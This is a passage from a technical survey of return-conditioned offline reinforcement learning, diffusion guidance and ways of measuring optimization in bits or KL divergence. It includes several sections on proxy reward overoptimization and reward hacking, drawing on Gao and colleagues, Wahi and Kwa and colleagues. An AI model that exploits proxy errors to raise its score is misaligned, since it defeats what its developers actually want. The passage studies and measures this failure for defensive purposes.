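| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 |
| Walker, medium | 73.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
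| Walker, replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 102.2 | 107.6 | 99.8 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

RvS collapsed on HalfCheetah when the data held no expert behaviour. But a method whose score holds steady as the requested reward rises doesn't necessarily score higher overall. Unmodified RvS and Decision Transformer scored about the same on Walker's replay data, and on replay data from a third robot, Hopper, RvS scored 87.7 and Decision Transformer 56.4.

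### Flattening the curve

Trajectory weighting, the first of the two changes, samples high-return trajectories more often during training without discarding the rest. A trajectory's weight shrinks exponentially as its return falls further below the highest in the data, and a second factor stops a few rare trajectories from dominating.

Conservative regularization trains the policy to handle requests for more reward than its data contain. It adds a random amount to the return labels of the best 5 percent of trajectories, enough to raise the starting label to at least the highest recorded return, then trains the network to choose the recorded actions anyway. If the best trajectory earned 100, a request for 150 should now produce roughly the behaviour that earned 95 to 100, and the achieved return levels off instead of falling as the request rises.

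Most of the protection seems to come from the second change, regularization. On HalfCheetah's medium data, Nguyen and colleagues measured scores of 16.2 for plain RvS, 4.0 with weighting alone and 40.7 with regularization alone. Weighting alone also lowered the score on Walker's medium data, from 73.3 to 54.5. On Walker's replay data, however, it raised the score from 54.0 to 61.2, and the two changes together raised it to 72.8.

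Nguyen and colleagues set the target at five times the highest recorded return on two Atari games with poor data. On Qbert, RvS then scored −0.4, slightly worse than random play and far worse than plain imitation, which takes no target and scored 17.3. The repaired version of RvS scored 19.1. The repaired policies also earned more than the best recorded return on both games, so the regularization does not prevent extrapolation.

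A simpler remedy is to cap the requested return at the highest return in the data. For RvS, that maximum wasn't always the best target. On Walker's medium data, 0.8 times the maximum worked better, but finding this out required trials in the simulator, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

### Following the target instead

Decision Transformer's stability may partly reflect how little it responds to the target. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found that, on data from a four-legged robot, its attention scores (the weights the network uses to combine its inputs) gave very little weight to the return labels. The policy earned far more than the target return, whichever target the operator set.

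They measured the gap between requested and achieved returns at seven evenly spaced targets, with the lowest set to 0 and the highest to 100. Decision Transformer's average error on replay data was 7.2 for HalfCheetah and 8.1 for Walker, consistent with the close match in Chen and colleagues' sweep. On medium data it was 36.9 for HalfCheetah and 37.3 for the four-legged robot. A policy that ignored the request and always earned exactly 50 would have had an error of 28.6.

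Tanaka and colleagues' own architecture processes the return labels separately and makes its processing of every state and action depend on them. Averaged over 12 robot datasets, it lowered the error from 19.5 to 10.8. If Nguyen and colleagues are right that a transformer is safe when asked for returns beyond its data because it can ignore the label, an architecture that can't ignore it may be less safe there. Tanaka and colleagues' error measurements don't settle this, because all their targets lay between roughly the bottom and top 5 percent of recorded returns.

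In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested target returns near and above the recorded maximum. They removed the best trajectories from the Hopper and Walker replay data and compared requested with achieved returns. Their method, Doctor, followed the target more closely than Decision Transformer did.

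Doctor doesn't rely on the label alone. At each step it

1. draws several targets close to the requested one;
2. generates a candidate action for each;
3. estimates every candidate's value with a learned verifier;
4. takes the action whose estimate is closest to the request.

If the verifier's estimates are within $\epsilon$ of the true values, the chosen action's value misses the target by at most $\rho + 2\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is the distance between the target and the value of the best available candidate. The $2\epsilon$ term arises because the verifier's estimate may be $\epsilon$ too low for the best candidate and $\epsilon$ too high for the chosen one, or the reverse. Adding candidates can reduce $\rho$ but not $\epsilon$.

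Without the verifier's selection, the average error on medium data rose from 12.0 to 28.6 for Walker and from 16.2 to 26.2 for HalfCheetah. For Hopper it rose only from 10.4 to 12.9, which is within the variation between training runs. Low targets can still be hard to match. In a small maze, targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced rewards of 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2.

When the target return exceeds every candidate's estimated value, Doctor takes the candidate with the highest estimate. This is sensible, but it turns the method into best-of-$n$ with a learned value function. An excessive target then selects for actions that the value function overrates, a risk that Decision Transformer avoided by having no value function.

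### A gamble that perfect learning gets wrong

Suppose a policy makes one choice between a safe action that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average. The recorded behaviour chose each half the time and earned 3 on average. With unlimited data and a perfect network, the formula for $\pi_g$ gives:

| Requested return | Action | Average return |
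|---|---|---|
| 5 | safe | 5 |
| 10 | gamble | 1 |
| 12 | undefined | depends on the network |

No trajectory in the data earned a reward of 12, so asking the policy for 12 exposes it to extrapolation error. Asking for 10 doesn't, because about one recorded trajectory in 20 earned exactly that. But all of those trajectories took the gamble, so the policy takes it too, and on average it earns a third of what the recorded behaviour earned. Better data can't fix this, because the policy can copy the action in a lucky trajectory but can't control the outcome.

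A request for a reward of 10 fails because of proxy error. A trajectory's reward of 10 is a proxy for its action being good, but when outcomes are random, a bad action can earn 10 by luck. This error is close to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it is harmful because the gamble is both worse on average and more variable.

Guidance can fail in the same way. If we tilt whole trajectories by $e^{wG}$, including outcomes that the policy doesn't control, and copy the resulting choice of action, the average return falls from 3.5 at $w = 0.2$ to 2.7 at $w = 0.5$ and 1.3 at $w = 1$. A planner that generates future states along with its actions can similarly drift toward plans that depend on luck. Frans and colleagues' method avoids this if its advantages are correct, because an advantage averages over luck before we apply the scale.

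Pei and colleagues' verifier could reintroduce the problem. Its training loss can penalize underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes its estimates toward good outcomes, even when those result from chance. If the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily, the gamble's estimated value is 5, the same as the safe action's.

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) credits Paster and colleagues (2022) with observing that conditioning on very high returns can amount to counting on luck. He also cites *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022), which concludes that return conditioning recovers the best policy only under strong assumptions. Outcomes must be nearly deterministic, because otherwise a high return may be due to luck, and the data must contain whole trajectories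 as good as the one requested.

### Good steps in separate trajectories

In one example, an agent passes through two rooms, and in each room action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. Nothing is random. The data contain two trajectories, A then B and B then A, so they cover every action in every room. The best possible return is 2, but both trajectories have a return of 1, so the policy's behavior is undefined when it is asked for 2. The return labels don't show which action is better, since both actions in the first room are labeled 1. A method that learns a separate value for each action in each room would find that A is better in both.

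Combining parts of different trajectories in this way is called stitching. In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) credit Brandfonbrener and colleagues with an informal counterexample. They prove that for any return-conditioned method that uses only the current state and label, there is a deterministic problem on which the policy gets a return at least 1/2 below the best possible, even though the data include every state and action. Two problems can have different rewards but identical labels, so no such method can do well on both. They also prove that Decision Transformer fails to stitch with some probability, however much history it receives.

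To create the missing trajectories, they learn a model of how the environment responds and simulate the recorded behaviour in it. They then train the return-conditioned policy on the simulated trajectories. In the two rooms, about a quarter of the simulations would choose A twice, so a request for a return of 2 would become meaningful. The result depends on how accurate the environment model is.

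### Conditioning on success as policy improvement

Russo asks what problem this kind of conditioning solves, if it doesn't generally find the best policy. He considers trajectories that simply succeed or fail and a policy that copies the actions from the successful ones. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the recorded behaviour's chance of success after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ its average chance in that state. Bayes' rule gives

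$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

This is guidance toward success at $w = 1$. If two equally common actions succeed 20 and 80 percent of the time, the new policy chooses them 20 and 80 percent of the time, and the success rate rises from 50 to 68 percent.

Russo proves that $\pi_+$ exactly solves a constrained optimization problem. The quantity it maximizes is the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits, which approximates the total improvement when the change is small. The constraint limits the chi-squared divergence,

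$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2$$

averaged over the states in successful trajectories. The limit is the average, over the same states, of what Russo calls action-influence, which is the variance of $Q/V$ under the old policy. It measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success, so the data set the limit and the user chooses nothing.

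At each state, three quantities are equal: the policy's average advantage divided by $V$, its chi-squared divergence from the old policy, and the action-influence. Because $\pi_+/\pi_0 = Q/V$, the divergence is the variance of $Q/V$. The average success rate of the new choices is $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]/V$. Subtracting $V$ from this rate and dividing by $V$ gives the same variance. In the example, all three quantities are 0.36, which matches the 36 percent rise in the success rate.

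None of these can be negative, and Russo shows that the improvement over a whole task is at least as large as this one-step gain. Exact success conditioning therefore never makes a policy worse, but the improvement can be very small. With success rates of 49.5 and 50.5 percent, the overall rate rises from 50 to 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the possible gain.

The chi-squared constraint is stricter about rare actions than the KL penalty behind exponential tilting. For a fixed limit, the most probability a policy can give to an action with frequency $\delta$ in the data scales like $\sqrt{\delta}$ under chi-squared and like $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under KL. Ignoring constants, an action seen once in a million choices could get a probability of at most 0.001 under chi-squared and 0.07 under KL.

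### When success means the wrong thing

The guarantee covers the success rate, so it is useful only if the success criterion matches what the user wants. For returns between 0 and 1, Russo describes a faithful criterion that labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its return, so the success rate equals the average return. Practitioners more often call a trajectory successful if its return exceeds a threshold, which is only a proxy for the return.

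Compared with the faithful criterion, a proxy multiplies the one-step gain in the true objective by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{action-influence under the proxy}}{\text{action-influence under the faithful criterion}}} \times \text{correlation of the two advantages}$$

The first factor is large when the proxy separates actions sharply. The second can be negative. Dividing the gamble's returns by 10 makes the formula applicable to it:

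| Success criterion | First factor | Correlation | Chance of safe action | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded behaviour) | – | – | 50% | 3.0 |
| Faithful | 1 | 1 | 83% | 4.3 |
| Return above 4 | 1.23 | 1 | 91% | 4.6 |
| Return above 9 | 1.50 | −1 | 0% | 1.0 |

A moderate threshold works better than the faithful criterion, but a high one reverses the improvement. Russo illustrates this with 100 options that give rewards between 0 and 1. One option's reward averages 0.9 and varies little, while the others average 0.5 but often give nearly 0 or nearly 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the good option succeeds 92 percent of the time and a typical other option 30 percent. At 0.99, the good option succeeds only 1.5 percent of the time and a typical other option 6.4 percent, so conditioning on success favours the worse options.

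Russo attributes the known failures of high targets to this mismatch between the success criterion and the objective. He also suggests using the divergence between the old and new policies as an indicator of improvement, because a developer can compute it without running the new policy. But the divergence measures improvement on the criterion the developer chose. In the gamble, it is 0.44 under the faithful criterion. It rises to 1.0 under the highest threshold, where the proxy's success rate doubles but the average return falls by two thirds.

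The diagnosis is convincing for exact conditioning, which the theorems describe. It doesn't explain why RvS collapsed on HalfCheetah, where the network was given a request outside its training data. Counting the recorded trajectories that meet the request helps to distinguish the two problems. If none do, the policy is extrapolating. If some do, the developer should check how the same actions turned out elsewhere in the data.

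## Can a guidance scale be converted into bits of optimization?

We can convert a guidance scale into bits of optimization, but only by measuring its effect with a particular base model, proxy and sampler. The same scale can amount to 11.5 bits with one proxy and about 1 bit with another. A common unit would still be useful, because guidance, best-of-$n$ and return targets all push toward a goal but their settings aren't directly comparable.

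### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

The best-known unit comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a preference ordering over outcomes and a default distribution, which describes what would happen without optimization. The optimization power of an outcome $x$ is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_{\text{default}}(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)$$

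If we reach the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good, which gives 2 bits of optimization. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. In the vividness example, where the base model is $N(0,1)$ and the proxy is $r = x$, about one base sample in 32,000 reaches $x = 4$, so an outcome at $x = 4$ has 14.9 bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) extends the measure to actions by averaging over the outcomes an action may produce. If we draw one sample from the base model, the share of base samples that score at least as high is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the average of its negative log is 1.44 bits. An unguided model therefore has 1.44 bits of optimization power by this measure, even though no optimization has been applied.

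The measure also doesn't depend on how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes always gets 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott reviews two ways to account for the size of the difference, and both have problems.

One measure takes the share of the default expected utility, counted upward from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as $x$, and converts it to bits with a negative base-2 logarithm. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the best supplies two thirds of the total and gets 0.58 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits, even though it doesn't change what can happen.

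The other, from John Wentworth, gives each outcome a target probability proportional to $2^{u}$, where $u$ is its utility. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utility. Doubling every utility doubles the bits without changing the preferences. A guidance scale on a reward has the same problem.

### What the number depends on

A commenter on MacDermott's post argues that choosing the default distribution is most of the problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so the amount of optimization it represents depends on what we assume would have happened anyway. Altair (2023) accepts this dependence in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*. The more we assume about a rocket in advance, the less surprising its arrival is, and the fewer bits of optimization we attribute to it.

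The base model is a natural default for generative models, which answers much of the objection, but we could also choose ordinary conditional sampling (a scale of 1) as the default. If one in 1,000 of the base model's pictures shows a malamute, sampling malamutes at a scale of 1 counts as about 10 bits measured from the base model and zero bits measured from conditional sampling. A published figure in bits therefore means little unless the paper states which default it used.

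The ordering matters even more. For the vividness example, here are the bits of four outcomes under the ordering given by the proxy, $x$, and under the ordering given by the true objective, $u = x - x^2/8$:

| Outcome | Bits, proxy ordering | Bits, true ordering |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 2$ | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| $x = 4$ | 14.9 | no limit |
| $x = 6$ | 29.9 | 5.5 |
| $x = 8$ | 50.5 | 1.0 |

The true objective is highest at $x = 4$, and the share of base samples that score as high is zero. Only one base sample in $10^{15}$ scores as high on the proxy as $x = 8$, but half of all base samples suit the user at least as well. In this section, "bits of optimization" therefore means bits toward the proxy unless I say otherwise.

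Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure leaves out effort, such as the number of trials. He replied that he only wanted to measure the size of the target, and that the difficulty of hitting it depends on the search method. For example, finding an outcome at $x = 4$ by drawing unguided samples takes about 32,000 attempts on average, whereas a guided sampler does the same amount of computing at $w = 4$ as at $w = 2$.

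A condition can also be unlikely without requiring anything we would ordinarily call optimization. Suppose someone asks for a picture of an apartment block at night and specifies which of its 20 windows are lit. If the base model lights each window independently with probability one half, only about one picture in a million fits, so the request amounts to 20 bits. But every pattern of windows is equally ordinary, so the picture looks like any other in the training data. Asking for the one picture in a million that a reward model rates highest also takes 20 bits, but this selects for exactly the pictures that the reward model may overrate.

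### KL divergence from the base model

Researchers usually measure optimization with the KL divergence of the guided distribution from the base model. It is zero for an unguided model, and it agrees with Yudkowsky's measure in one important case. If we keep only the base samples whose proxy value exceeds some threshold, every surviving sample becomes more probable by the same factor, one over the share that survived. The KL divergence is the log of that factor. Keeping the best one in 32,000 thus costs 14.9 bits by either measure. (KL formulas with natural logs give nats, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits.)

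For exact tilting we can work out how KL depends on the scale. The log of $p_w/p$ is $w\,r(x) - \log Z(w)$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p) = w\,\mathbb{E}_w[r] - \log Z(w)$$

The derivative of $\mathbb{E}_w[r]$ is $\mathrm{Var}_w(r)$ and the derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is $\mathbb{E}_w[r]$. By the product rule, two terms cancel and leave

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p) = w\,\mathrm{Var}_w(r)$$

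KL therefore increases with the guidance scale $w$ at a rate of $w$ times the variance of the proxy among samples at that scale. Multiplying the reward by ten and dividing $w$ by ten leaves KL unchanged, so KL, unlike $w$, does not depend on the units of the reward.

In the vividness example, the variance is 1 at every scale and KL is $w^2/2$ nats. At $w = 4$ this is 8 nats, or 11.5 bits, less than the 14.9 bits that Yudkowsky's measure gives for an outcome at the mean. The 14.9 bits correspond to keeping only base samples above 4, which gives a narrow distribution with a mean of 4.2. The tilted distribution has a mean of 4 and is as wide as the base. It has the lowest KL of all distributions with an average proxy of 4.

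Now suppose the proxy is $\log \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This is the log of the probability that a classifier assigns to a picture being vivid, if that probability rises toward 1 as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. The proxy ranks every pair of pictures exactly as $x$ does, but its slope shrinks as the probability approaches 1. The most likely value of $x$ at scale $w$ solves $x = w/(1+e^{x})$.

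| Proxy | $w$ | Most likely outcome | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| $x$ | 4 | 4 | 11.5 |
| $\log\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ | 1 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| $\log\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ | 4 | 1.04 | 1.0 |

With this second proxy, we would have to raise the scale to about 222 to make $x = 4$ the most likely outcome. In the even more extreme two-interval example of Chidambaram and colleagues, the classifier is perfect, so if the classes are equally common, exact tilting amounts to 1 bit of optimization at every positive scale, whether 0.1 or 100. The scale alone is therefore not a unit of optimization.

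### Best-of-n and the scaling curves

Best-of-$n$ has a simple formula for KL. Suppose no two samples have the same proxy value, and let $F(x)$ be the share of base samples that score below $x$. Best-of-$n$ multiplies the probability of $x$ by $nF(x)^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ draws could be $x$ and the others must all score lower. Averaging the log of this factor over the winners gives

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

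For $n = 1{,}000$ this is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound when outputs can repeat. Many papers had treated it as exact for language models too. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one is better. Even if best-of-$n$ always returns the better answer, its KL is only 1 bit, but the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the base model's probability of the winning output, and it stays close to the true value in their examples.

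For soft best-of-$n$, the number of candidates puts a ceiling on what the scale can do. Picking one of $n$ candidates can't make any output more than $n$ times as probable, so the KL is at most $\log n$. An expression in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows how the two settings combine. If the reward lies between 0 and $R$, the KL is at most

$$\log \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-wR}}$$

With 16 candidates, this bound is 1.3 bits at $wR = 1$ and 4.0 bits at $wR = 8$, and raising the scale further adds almost nothing.

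The classic experiments on KL and overoptimization used language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human users. They used its judgements to train smaller proxy reward models, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the larger model's "gold" reward. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gains in gold reward:

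$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 14 bits.

The vividness example follows the same curve. The expected true objective rises by $w - w^2/8$, and since $w = \sqrt{2}\,d$, the gain is $d(\sqrt{2} - d/4)$. The square root appears because shifting a normal distribution by $m$ takes $m^2/2$ nats, so each equal step toward the proxy takes more nats than the last. The first 2.9 bits raise the true objective by 1.5, the next 8.7 bits raise it by only 0.5, and the 14.4 bits after that lower it by 0.5.

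Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. They concluded that KL gives clean trends for a fixed method, but "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". They reasoned that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without adding reward. This makes KL a doubtful common unit for guidance scales and best-of-$n$.

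They also tested a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. It raised the proxy reward obtained at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so its effect resembled early stopping.

The 2022 curves didn't explain how the useful amount of KL depends on the data behind the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* addresses this with a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain in true reward from a KL of $K$ nats is then at most

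$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. To make 8 nats worth spending, $pM$ must be about 1,500. If only one response in 1,000 is relevant to a prompt, that means 1.5 million comparisons.

The paper's experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons as training data. The highest gold reward grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit only slightly better than $\log M$ ($R^2$ of 0.992 against 0.990), but the evidence for it was stronger with the two larger models.

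The theorem identifies when more KL stops helping, but it doesn't predict the downturn. The proof shows that the bound is nearly attainable by using a proxy equal to the average true reward given the data. With that proxy, the expected proxy and true reward are the same for every policy, so optimizing harder may fail to raise the expected true reward but can't lower it. A decline requires a proxy with systematic errors, as real reward models have.

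### Measuring KL in a real sampler

A guided image model doesn't output the probability of its images, so KL takes some work to estimate. The method depends on whether the sampler adds noise at each step.

If it does, we can compare the guided and unguided samplers one step at a time. Guidance shifts the average outcome of a step by some vector $\delta_t$ and leaves the noise, of size $\sigma_t$, unchanged. The KL divergence between the guided and unguided versions of that step is $\|\delta_t\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$. In classifier guidance the shift is $w\sigma_t^2$ times the classifier's gradient $g_t$, so each step costs

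$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\sigma_t^2\,\|g_t\|^2 \ \text{nats}$$

We add these amounts over all steps and average over guided runs. For example, 1,000 steps that each shift the picture by 0.2 noise standard deviations add up to 20 nats, or 29 bits. In the limit of small steps, the sum becomes half the expected integral of the squared guidance term, measured in units of the noise (*Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, 2026). *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the same squared difference between scores as a training penalty.

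This sum is the KL between whole sampling paths, so it is an upper bound on the KL between outputs. If guidance pushes a picture left early in sampling and back right later, both pushes add to the path KL even if the output is unchanged. Exact guidance changes the probability of a path only according to the reward at its end, so paths that lead to the same output keep their relative probabilities and the two KLs are equal.

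For a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, the step-by-step method fails. Guided and unguided runs from the same noise follow entirely different paths, so the KL between their paths is infinite, even when the KL between their outputs is small. Instead, we can track how the sampler changes density by stretching or squeezing space:

1. Generate a guided sample and add up the expansion along its path. Together with the density of the starting noise, this gives the sample's log-density under guidance.
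2. Run the unguided sampler backward from the same sample to get its log-density under the base model.
3. Average the difference between the two over many guided samples.

The base density estimate is least reliable at high guidance, where it matters most. If strong guidance produces a picture unlike the training data, step 2 evaluates the network on that picture, so the measurement includes the network's extrapolation error.

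In Bradley and Nakkiran's example, where the base distribution is $N(0,2)$ and the conditional distribution is $N(0,1)$, the number of bits depends heavily on the sampler. At $w = 4$, the exact tilt is 0.6 bits from the base, DDPM's output is 0.8 bits away and DDIM's is 1.3 bits away. At $w = 8$, the figures are 0.9, 1.3 and 3.3 bits, in the same order. Because every distribution here is normal and centred on zero, DDIM's output at $w = 4$ can be matched to an exact tilt, the one at $w = 15$.

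Some published shortcuts for estimating the KL are less suitable for strong guidance. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) approximates the KL of a diffusion model through its training loss. This is reasonable for a fine-tuned network, but a guided prediction is generally not the score of the distribution the sampler produces. *CoDe* (2025) draws 1,000 samples from each model in a toy problem, fits a normal distribution to each set, and computes the KL between the fits. For an image with 10,000 coordinates, the covariance alone would have 50 million entries to estimate.

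The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *Training Free Guided Flow Matching with Optimal Control* (2024) gives a bound for deterministic samplers, but it bounds the KL of the base model from the guided one, which is the reverse of the quantity used here. For DDIM at $w = 8$ in the example above, the direction used here gives 2.3 nats and the reverse gives 125 nats.

### Why we can't simply count samples

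We could apply Yudkowsky's definition more directly by generating many unguided pictures and counting how many score at least as high as a guided one. This works for weak guidance, but at 20 bits we would expect only one such picture in a million. To estimate the share to within about 10 percent, we would need roughly 100 such pictures, which means generating 100 million. At one picture per second, that would take three years, and each further bit would double the time.

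Fitting a curve to a smaller sample and extrapolating doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on the shape of the tail. A score five standard deviations above the mean corresponds to 21.7 bits if scores are normally distributed, but only 11.2 bits if they follow a Laplace distribution, where both tails fall off exponentially. A few thousand samples contain little evidence about the tail's shape that far out.

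Kwa and colleagues had the same difficulty with reward models, so they also used a search algorithm to look for token sequences with extreme scores. The best sequence they found for Starling 7B-alpha scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. Using it in 1 percent of answers would add 13.4 nats (19 bits) of KL and raise average reward by about 0.02. This suggests that extreme scores exist but require a lot of KL to reach, at least with sequences found by this kind of search.

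### A calibration sweep

A developer can build a conversion table for a particular system by running a sweep. They fix the base model, the proxy, the sampler and the number of steps, then generate samples at a range of scales from 0 upward. For each scale, they record the KL from the base model, the average proxy score, and an independent measure of the true objective. Recording the effective guidance scale as well would help others compare methods that modify the guidance term.

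Recording the variance of the proxy also provides a check. Under exact tilting, KL equals the integral of $w\,\mathrm{Var}_w(r)$ from zero to the chosen scale, so a developer can estimate it from the sweep without calculating densities. If this estimate clearly disagrees with the one from the sampler's path or densities, the sampler is probably not producing the tilted distribution. But a path estimate can also exceed the KL of the outputs, so for a stochastic sampler the disagreement alone doesn't show where the error is.

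Published sweeps usually don't report the KL. *Best-of-$N$ Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) compares three guidance methods at scales of 1, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, plotting ImageReward against CLIP score. Raising the scale from 1 to 7.5 with one of them, UG, improved ImageReward but lowered the CLIP score, which the paper describes as reward hacking. The other two methods had better trade-offs between the two scores. Reporting the KL could have shown whether UG moved further from the base model than the other two for the same ImageReward, or equally far in a worse direction.

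Reporting KL makes results easier to transfer, because rescaling the reward changes the best guidance scale but not the best KL. But a team that replaces its reward model has to repeat the sweep, because the new model may make errors on different samples.

### Does KL predict damage?

KL can predict overoptimization quite well for a single proxy and method, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. It is much less reliable for comparing different proxies or methods.

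Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, proves a limit on the damage. Suppose the proxy's error always lies in an interval of width $B$. Then moving a distance of $\mathrm{KL}$ nats from the base model changes the average error by at most

$$B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

This guarantee holds, but it is weak. The average error can never change by more than $B$, whatever the KL, so the bound is uninformative once KL exceeds 2 nats, or 2.9 bits. In the vividness example, KL reaches that level at $w = 2$, well before the downturn.

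Wahi also shows that a larger distance need not mean a larger error. Suppose three outputs are equally likely and all have a true reward of zero, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a reward of 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 moves the distribution 0.280 nats from the original and reduces the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 moves it only 0.013 nats but increases the average error to 0.40, because the faulty output becomes more likely.

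In another of Wahi's examples, there are five possible outputs and two proxies. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, while proxy B overrates a useless output that the base model already produces half the time. The base model's average true reward is 0.31. Using the formula for KL under exact tilting, we can work out how many bits each proxy needs to do its damage:

| Proxy | $w$ | KL in bits | Average true reward |
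|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.7 | 0.67 |
| A | 20 | 3.8 | 0.40 |
| B | 20 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

With proxy A, the true reward more than doubles before it falls, and after 3.8 bits it is still above its starting value. With proxy B, the true reward falls by more than two thirds after only 0.7 bits. A developer who allowed 1 bit of KL because it seemed small would be safe with proxy A but not with proxy B.

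Low KL is even less reassuring when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues' proof that a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no KL relies on extreme scores being only moderately rare. Suppose an error exceeds any number $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million samples. A policy that raises their share to 1 percent adds about 20 to its average proxy score, with a KL of 0.12 bits. Errors above a million occur once in $10^{12}$ samples, and raising their share to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, but requires only 0.0002 bits. A policy can therefore get the same gain with less KL by exploiting more extreme errors. These gains don't improve the true objective if the errors are unrelated to it.

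If the proxy has light tails, a small KL divergence can't produce an arbitrarily large increase in its average. For a normally distributed proxy with standard deviation $\sigma$, a KL of $K$ nats can raise the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives bounds of this kind from the tails of the reward under the base model.

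A large KL doesn't guarantee a gain in the true objective when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, either. Kwa and colleagues also considered keeping only outputs whose proxy exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, optimization power by Yudkowsky's measure grows without limit. But if the error is independent of the true objective and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true objective returns to its base value. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded proxy prevents this. A classifier's log-probability can't exceed zero, so classifier guidance avoids this failure, though not the others.

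KL also has little to do with what people notice. The faint pattern from earlier shifts each of 10,000 pixels by 0.05. If the pixels are independent with a standard deviation of 1, adding this pattern to every picture gives a KL of 12.5 nats, or 18 bits, but a viewer might see no difference. Restricting the model to malamutes, which make up one picture in 1,000, gives a KL of only 10 bits but changes what every picture shows.

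### Power toward the proxy and mere displacement

Gao and colleagues' objection that KL includes changes unrelated to the reward has a partial answer. We can split the KL of any sampler into the part that its proxy score requires and an excess. Let $q$ be the distribution of the sampler's outputs, and let $w^*$ be the scale at which exact tilting would give the same average proxy. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{w^*} \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{w^*})$$

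The identity holds because $\log(p_{w^*}/p)$ depends on a sample only through its proxy value, and $q$ and $p_{w^*}$ have the same average proxy value. The first term is the smallest KL divergence from $p$ that any method needs to reach that average, so it measures optimization toward the proxy. The second term measures the additional shift away from $p$ that did not raise the average proxy value.

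Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas for one-particle guidance let us calculate both terms. With base $N(0,1)$ and reward $-(x-3)^2$, the results in bits are:
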